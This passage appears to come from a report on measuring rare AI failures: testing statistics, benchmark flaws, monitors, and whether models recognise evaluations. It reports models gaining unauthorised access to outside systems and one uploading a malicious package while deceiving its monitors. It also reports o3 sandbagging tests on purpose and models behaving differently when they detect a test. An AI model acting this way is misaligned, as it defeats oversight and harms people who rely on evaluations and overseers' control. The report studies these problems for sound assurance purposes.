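The rule assumes that the failure rate stays fixed, that whoever grades the tests notices every failure, that the trials are independent and that the tests resemble real use.

Test writers often break the independence assumption by producing many versions of one question from a template. A model that handles one version will probably handle some of the others, so each version adds less evidence than an independent test would. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 tests provide as much evidence as roughly 2,900 independent ones. The bound in the example then rises from 300,000 failures a day to about a million.

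It matters even more that the tests resemble real use. Without some reason to think they do, finding no failures in testing puts no limit on failures in use. Agency staff might write test questions in full sentences, while claimants type fragments on a phone or paste in a letter from a landlord. Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they might still represent attacks, as their designers intended.

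A failure rate applies to a particular mix of questions, but an adversary, such as a fraudster, chooses his own. If one wording in a billion makes the assistant reveal another claimant's details, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Anyone who finds that wording can use it again and share it with others, and for them the failure rate may be close to 100%.

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without special wording to get around their safety training. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they repeated each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

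Testers can respond by attacking the system themselves, but they have to count the results differently. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each based on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. That one trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. Kaur calculates that a tester using ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 safe results, with no failures, to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But to know the 90% figure, testers must first try their campaign on a model they know is unsafe, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish the results of such tests.

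### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

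Fixing bugs during testing doesn't rule out rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed failures in a command and control system as its developers debugged it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

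Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic about measuring software reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in real life but that engineers can test quickly.

Language models partly fit that exception. A developer can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real claimants to ask questions, so producing 300 million answers is feasible for a large company. Deciding whether the answers are right is harder. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it. Marking these answers by hand would take 2,800 years of work, which gives developers a strong incentive to have an AI system do it.

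### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Recording only passes and failures in a clean test wastes information, because some questions come much closer to causing a failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures. For each test question, they estimate the probability *p* that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that these scores should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit a line to the scores and extend it to a larger number of questions.

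When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is useful for a developer deciding whether to investigate further, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim. Their largest simulated deployments were a thousand times the size of the test set, while a deployment of a billion questions would be a million times the size of a 1,000-question test set. They expect the method to extend that far, but checking would be prohibitively expensive. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source, so their results don't cover attackers who adapt.

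Angell and colleagues make rare failures easier to count by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses how to measure rare failures in models that testers can only query.

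Each of these estimates applies to one request, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They can use a set of such estimates to predict average and worst-case rates for new requests, but only if the new requests resemble the old ones.

### Right once and right every time

Even on easy questions, a model that usually succeeds may not do so consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests this with 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. One prompt asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A family stayed in the benchmark only if at least three out of four people solved the original. The researchers ran each prompt six times on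 18 models and calculated how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the stricter consistency measure. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences in consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on consistency (92.4% to 63.0%). Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

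Repeating a question doesn't always help. With four tries at each prompt instead of one, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all its failures were on prompts that it got wrong every time. Other models were more erratic. Across all 18, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model always failed, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes failed. If the benefits assistant behaves like GPT-6.2 Astra, a claimant whose question it gets wrong will probably get a wrong answer however often she asks.

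The results also support the earlier warning about interpolating between test questions. Among the 12 best models, failure on one prompt only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. In most of the four-prompt families where these models failed at all, only one prompt caused failures, so a tester who tried only the other three would have seen none.

These percentages don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had gotten wrong in earlier trials. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Individuals solved 90.8% of the original prompts, less than the best models did in a single try, and weren't asked to repeat them or try the variants. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the benefits agency should worry more about photographed letters than typed questions.

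### One flaw in many places

Scale affects how failures cluster as well as their average number. Suppose each of 1,000 officials has a 1% chance of misreading a new housing rule. About ten will misread it, roughly 1% of claimants will get bad advice, and colleagues may notice the discrepancy. Now suppose one assistant replaces all the officials and has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule. Most likely nobody gets bad advice, but there is a 1% chance that everybody does. The average harm is the same in both cases, but the agency can handle the officials' errors through ordinary appeals, while the assistant's error could overwhelm the agency. However, a single correction would fix the assistant for everyone.

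In a correlated failure, many failures share a common cause, which may lie outside the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one incorrectly applied setting disabled Anthropic's filters on all the traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. If the filters had failed at random on one exchange in a million, about 133 exchanges would have gone unfiltered.

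How much it helps to have a different model check the answers depends on whether the two models err independently. If they do, and each errs once in 1,000 answers, both will be wrong only once in a million. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for software, where separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification, and concluded that engineers could not simply assume the versions would fail independently. Confirming independence at very low failure rates would take as much testing as the extra versions were meant to save.

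Kelly and colleagues found overlapping failures among AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three. In families that at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. A second model can still catch many errors, but because failures overlap, multiplying the two models' error rates will underestimate how often both fail.

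### Conflicting laws and values

Some of the cross-border conflicts that worried the CDEI are between laws. For example, Germany punishes public denial of the Holocaust, while the United States generally protects it as free speech. A developer can often handle such conflicts by applying different rules in each country, if it knows where the user is and which law applies.

Conflicts of values are harder to settle, even within one country. One benefits agency may want its assistant to encourage people to claim, because many who qualify never apply, while another may want it to discourage doubtful claims. Both policies can be lawful, and an answer that one agency considers helpful may be a failure for the other. The developer can let each customer adjust the model, but somebody still has to set the limits on those adjustments.

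Nobody can count failures without first defining them. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* calculates risk under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, while the broadest also counts gibberish and any reply that doesn't refuse the request. If countries define failure differently, they will calculate different failure rates from the same answers.

Pooling tests from many countries can also hide a local problem. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests without a failure, distributed in proportion to where its users live, and 1% of those users live in one small country. Only 100 of the tests concern that country, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate there, a hundred times the worldwide bound. A regulator in that country would have good reason to ask for local tests.

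### Anthropic's search of its own records

Rare failures can be hard to find even after they have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude's instructions stated it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

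The three incidents involved six runs. A random sample of 10,000 runs from the 141,006 would have missed all six about 64% of the time.

Anthropic's first scan missed a fourth incident. To work quickly, the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff identified the set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. (The total of four leaves out an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing.)

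Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed all of these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

People could not realistically have done this work. At five minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 400 years to review, and some of the runs in the incidents lasted over 30 hours. An AI reviewer can examine every flagged record instead of a small sample.

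The reviewer's own failure rate is much less certain. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, a reviewer that finds only 47% of them would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the initial scan flagged, so it never saw any incidents the scan missed.

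A reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the model it examines. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards, and found that they would have caught two of the three incidents in the test but missed the most worrying one. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation. The monitors treated this claim as true despite considerable evidence against it.

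Using a reviewer from another company would help if it made different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had a Claude model and a Gemini model classify the causes of wrong answers in their benchmark, and the two agreed in 84% of cases. This suggests the classifications are consistent, but it doesn't rule out shared errors. To measure how much a reviewer misses, a developer could hide a few hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer finds.

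### Does wide use supply its own evidence?

Scale also provides more evidence about how rare failures are. If a model handles a billion real questions in a day without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3 in a billion, a far lower bound than any laboratory test can establish. Because the questions come from actual users, including attackers, this evidence also largely avoids the problem of making tests resemble use. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, concluded that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. If so, the evidence can only come from use.

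The weakness of this argument is that "without a failure" usually means "without a failure that anybody noticed". If monitoring catches a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record of *n* uses gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(*dn*), not 3/*n*. With a detection rate of 1%, a clean day of a billion uses is compatible with 300 failures. If nobody knows the detection rate, the record supports no bound. The setting that disabled Anthropic's filters also stopped flagged traffic from being logged, so, according to The Next Web, nobody could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts.

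Monitoring after release can replace proof before release when people can detect failures, each failure does limited and reversible harm, and someone can correct the system before the harm builds up. All three conditions may hold if the benefits assistant misstates a weekly payment. Officials can check a random sample of answers every day, contact the affected claimants and pay what they are owed. The agency could also start with a small number of uses and expand if it can cope with the likely number of failures. After 1,000 uses with no failures, it can be reasonably confident of no more than about 30 in the next 10,000.

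Complaints alone would not be enough to find wrong answers. A claimant who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may never apply, and she has no reason to complain about an answer she believes. The agency would have to look for such errors, for example by having officials independently answer a random sample of the same questions.

Monitoring can't replace proof of safety before deployment when a single failure is intolerable. If a model gives somebody workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, learning about it the next day doesn't undo the harm. Past use is also a poor guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Jones and colleagues suggest watching for near misses by tracking how close real queries come to producing dangerous behaviour. This could give a developer time to act before the first failure, but only if the danger grows gradually enough to forecast.

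A monitor that blocks harmful outputs before they reach anyone can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the target is one failure in 100 million uses and the monitor stops 99% of the model's failures, the model itself can fail up to once in a million uses. About 3 million tests without a failure would support that claim about the model, and another 300 tests in which the monitor catches every failure would support the claim about the monitor, though the combined confidence is somewhat below 95%. The total is about a hundredth of the 300 million tests needed without a monitor. But the 300 failures have to resemble the ones the model would really produce, which are too rare to collect. Testers would have to provoke or invent them, and could easily leave out the kind that misleads the monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did.

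## Why evidence about an AI system ages or misleads

Running 3 million questions without a failure gives a tester evidence about one version of one model, set up in one way. If the system then changes, that evidence may describe a system that nobody uses any more. If the test never measured what it appeared to measure, the evidence was misleading from the start.

### What exactly did the assessor check?

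Suppose an assessor examines the benefits assistant in March and reports favourably. In April the developer updates the underlying model. In May the contractor lets the assistant open claimants' files, and in June the agency pays for more computation so the model can reason for longer before it answers. The assistant keeps its name, and the March report stays on the agency's website.

The April update most obviously weakens the evidence. Running 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound on the March version's failure rate, but that bound doesn't apply to a model with different parameters. A slightly updated model will probably behave much like the old one, but nobody can confirm that without testing it. The May change adds kinds of failure that the assessor could not have found, such as showing one claimant another's file.

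The June change is easy to overlook because the model itself did not change. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI about a well-known coding benchmark, records a similar case. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (the software that lets a model take actions and see the results), its test environments and its limits on the number of tokens a model could use. When it retested key models, they did significantly better.

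A score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget together. A bigger budget that raises the score would please someone buying a coding tool, but it could also overturn a developer's argument that its model is too weak to help with a cyberattack, even if the model hasn't changed. Nobody can tell whether an old result still applies without knowing in detail how the test was run. Epoch AI, for example, reports that it used 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems, allowed no network access, told models not to modify the tests, and capped each attempt at 2 million newly processed tokens and 20 million reused ones.

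### Certificates, change plans and continuous assurance

A fixed certificate covers one version of a product and becomes invalid when the product changes significantly. This works for products whose design rarely changes, such as kettles. If the benefits assistant changes every month, the agency can freeze the old version and forgo improvements, pay for a new assessment each time, or keep displaying a certificate that no longer describes the product. The last option is the cheapest, which is a good reason to include an expiry condition in the certificate.

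The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the makers of some AI medical devices another option, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a plan might let a company use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided the program still detects a stated share of tumours.

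Such a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. The benefits agency could write one for new payment rates or updated guidance, since it knows what those changes will look like and how to test them. A new general-purpose model is much harder to cover. Its developer isn't a party to the agency's plan, and even the developer may not know what the model can do until after training.

Continuous assurance replaces occasional examinations with checks that run all the time. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic audits based on documents can't keep up with AI agents. They point to cyber security, where companies moved from periodic checklists to constant monitoring of whether their defences work. Their scheme turns a legal duty into a specific claim about the system, then identifies the risk to that claim, the control meant to address the risk, and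 the evidence that the control works. Each check passes or fails, and the results feed into a verdict on the claim, the system and eventually the whole organisation.

At the benefits agency, the duty might be to give claimants accurate information, and one claim would be that the assistant gives current payment rates correctly. As a control, the contractor updates the documents whenever a rate changes. For evidence, a program sends the assistant 200 questions about rates every night and compares the answers with the official table. If the assistant fails, the agency withdraws the claim the next morning and finds out why it failed.

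Some events should trigger a fuller reassessment even if the nightly checks are clean:

- a new version of the model, or a large increase in the computation it uses;
- a new tool or permission, such as access to claimants' files;
- a change in the law or in the agency's guidance;
- a shift in who uses the assistant or what they ask;
- a serious incident, or news of a successful attack on another product built on the same model.

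The agency will normally know about new permissions and changes in the law or its own guidance. It may not hear about a new version of the model or an attack on another product, so its contracts should require the developer and contractor to report these.

Retesting mainly takes up staff time. Marking 10,000 answers at a minute each takes one person about a month, so monthly updates would keep someone marking permanently. The agency can avoid most of this work by putting the same questions to the old and new versions and marking only the answers that differ in substance. If 3% differ, marking those 300 answers takes five hours. Staff also have to investigate false alarms. With 20 checks a night, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would investigate about 73 a year and might start to ignore real alarms.

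Continuous assurance also favours whatever a program can check, such as payment rates, so a dashboard may show every check passing while nobody is checking whether the assistant gives good advice. The evidence for Lupo and colleagues' scheme is thin. They compared thirteen existing frameworks using a benchmark they had designed, found that all of them fell short, and then gave their own framework a top rating of "posture-ready" on the same benchmark. They also applied their framework to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, which is evidence that an organisation could set it up but not that it would catch failures earlier.

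Repeating a test can also make it less informative, even while the assistant keeps passing. The contractor will learn which questions the agency asks every night and may innocently adjust the assistant until it answers them well. The questions may also end up in the next model's training data.

### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the highest achievable mark that it can no longer distinguish between them. It is contaminated when models have been trained on its questions or answers. Its scoring is faulty when it marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right. SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI re-ran, had all three problems.

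Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the issue was fixed, and has to write its own fix. The model succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests taken from the project's original fix. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each.

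In the six months to February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and serious flaws were found in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault while the tests checked for three.

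That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no model could fairly pass those 82, a model that solved every sound problem would score about 84%, so a model that scored 80.9% was already close to the maximum.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem word for word, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

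Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't cancel out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that setting. On such a problem, a model that remembers the answer passes where an equally skilled one fails. Near the ceiling, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the benchmark more than better programming.

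OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults made the benchmark too easy, because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass.

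OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its first audit also covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it can't show how many problems models passed undeservedly. But OpenAI published examples that others can check, and the faults in them are easy to see.

A developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability needs a test that the model fails. Once models pass, the test is saturated, and the developer has to find a harder one or rely on judgement. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, objects that the company's verdict on the model's autonomy rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with saturated tests in its August 2026 risk report, as did the UK AI Security Institute with its hardest simulated computer network.

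### Can models tell when somebody is testing them?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it otherwise would. It may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. It may also behave better than usual.

A model may recognise a test, mention it or act on it, and a high rate of one doesn't imply a high rate of the others. The evidence is strongest on recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models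 scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) had tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models would detect unprompted, because asking a model whether something is a test gives it a strong hint that it might be. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The result also depends on who wrote the transcripts, since all the models judged conversations written by Claude models to be more lifelike than others.

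How often models mention being tested varies widely. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked o3 through a stage of training that rewarded success at tasks. On tests of whether the model behaved as intended, the share of attempts in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training included no tests of that kind. On tests of its abilities, the rate stayed at zero.

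Other papers report much lower rates. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies how models exploit loopholes in tasks, found an extremely low rate. These figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different tests, some of which look far more like tests than others.

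A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for signs of this inside Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, reasoning that a good description should allow a good reconstruction. They read descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing signs of recognition if any description referred to a test.

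By this measure, the rate of awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code, compared with under 1% for real conversations. Test awareness is thus a fourth problem with SWE-bench Verified.

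The method has serious limits. The descriptions sometimes invent details, and the choice of 50 points is arbitrary, so a result of 26% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness of being tested than the model openly stated. But the measure fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic and rose when they artificially strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested. It is best used to compare one test with another.

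### Does awareness change what models do?

Test results can mislead because, in some cases, AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests if they see no real consequences. Test results may therefore either hide or exaggerate the danger.

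An AI system's mistaken belief that it is being tested can itself be dangerous, as it was when Claude Mythos 5 took a real software repository for part of a simulation.

Evidence of deliberate underperformance is scarcer. OpenAI told o3 that it was taking a test and that a score above a certain threshold would prevent its release. The released version scored badly on purpose in 10.8% of attempts, up from 1.7% before the last stages of training. This test gave the model an explicit reason to do badly, so the result doesn't show how often it underperforms on purpose in ordinary tests.

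To look for underperformance in more ordinary conditions, Anthropic had another Claude model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities in versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit cases, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If the grader missed none, the rule of three would put the rate of explicit cases below about 0.3%. But the grader's miss rate is unknown, and in a passage that Mowshowitz also quotes, Anthropic accepted that subtle underperformance which the model never mentions "could easily go undetected".

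### Why a clean result supports two hypotheses

A model that behaves well in a test may be safe, or it may be unsafe and have recognised the test. The more likely the second explanation is, the less the result should reassure anyone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test. An unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test has a 5% chance of passing by luck. In the first scenario, no model can recognise the test. In the second, 60% of unsafe models recognise it and behave well, so an unsafe model's chance of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62%.

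Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model that passes is unsafe. In the first scenario, it is (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 1), or about 0.6%. In the second, 0.62 replaces 0.05, and the probability is about 6.4%.

| Invented figures | Nobody recognises the test | 60% of unsafe models recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion before the test | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that an unsafe model passes | 5% | 62% |
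| Suspicion after one pass | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| Suspicion after ten independent passes | practically zero | 6.25% |

The last row matters most for anyone planning a large testing programme. If the models that recognise one test recognise all of them, further tests of the same kind catch only models that don't recognise them, and the suspicion never falls below 6.25%. Even the 300 million clean tests that a widely used model might need would not bring it below that level, though a different kind of test might.

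Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often mentioned being tested. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) records that the outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment. That was the right decision on these grounds, because a favourable report would have been much less informative than it seemed.

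### Making tests harder to recognise

Assessors mostly try to make tests look more like real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts in eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Signs of test awareness fell or stayed level in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Another method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model being tested write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the earlier replies still carry the style of the model that wrote them, which affects how much the conversation looks like a test.

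Researchers with access to a model's internals can weaken its internal signals of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. An outside assessor who can only send prompts to a model can't do this.

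Training a model to stop mentioning tests may hide the sign that it behaves differently in them without changing the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. After they suppressed every detectable mention of being tested in one model, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between how often it added the labels in tests and in use. In another, smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. OpenAI faced a similar uncertainty in practice with o3, in a test where the model could falsify records. Over the later stages of training, reasoning about how it might be graded or monitored fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons,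 or it may have learned not to write its reasoning down. OpenAI said it was still working on how to tell the difference.

### Strategy or artificial tests?

Sceptics doubt that any of this amounts to a strategy. Many safety tests are contrived. In one example, a model's inbox contains evidence that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. A person would also suspect a set-up, and saying so is not scheming. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this reading. Most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested, and the awareness it did find depended on whether the task was plausible. Removing instructions to reflect on their situation eliminated that awareness, even in capable models. Knecht and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that saying they are in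 a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

OpenAI's own findings also give the sceptics some support. OpenAI could not tell from o3's written reasoning why the model misbehaved, and models that reasoned about graders and monitors sometimes behaved well and sometimes badly.

One reply to the sceptics is that whether a model is acting strategically doesn't matter much for assurance. If it behaves differently in tests only because they look artificial, the results are still a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The sceptics' explanation gives assessors a reason to build better tests, but it doesn't make the old results more reliable.

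Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested responds to incentives as well as to artificial surroundings. OpenAI ran two equally artificial versions of its underperformance test, one in which a high score would block the model's release and one in which a low score would. During training, awareness rose significantly only in the version where a high score would block release. Awareness also seems to be growing. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compared two versions of an open model that differed only in about three extra weeks of one training stage, and the later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. The paper also cites work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are.

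The sceptics are probably right that much of the behaviour recorded so far is a reaction to implausible tests. Nobody has yet measured how often a released model behaves differently in ordinary safety tests than in use because it detects that it is being tested. An assessor would need this figure to replace the invented 60% in the example above, but it is hard to obtain because nobody can directly observe whether a model has detected a test.

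The benefits agency can largely avoid the problem by checking a random sample of the assistant's answers to real claimants, because there is no test for the assistant to recognise. Developers can't do the same for rare and dangerous behaviour. They have too few real cases to sample, and the more extreme the situations they invent, the less those situations resemble ordinary use.

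## What developers can show about their own systems

Most of what developers publish about rare and dangerous behaviour is argument. They observe some things about a model, assume others, and infer from both what it will do. Outsiders can check that reasoning only if the developer explains it clearly enough for them to find the weak points.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case has four parts. The claim is that a system is safe enough for a certain use. The evidence consists of test results, records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that are easier to support. The assumptions are the premises accepted without support in the argument.

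Suppose the benefits agency claims that its assistant won't show one claimant's file to another. It argues that a conventional program, rather than the model, selects which file to open, and opens only the file of whoever has logged in. As evidence, it offers tests of the program and a month of access logs. It assumes that the person who logs in is the claimant. But a charity worker might log in for a dozen clients from one computer, so the claim could be false even if every test passes. If the agency writes down its assumption, a reader who knows how charities work can object.

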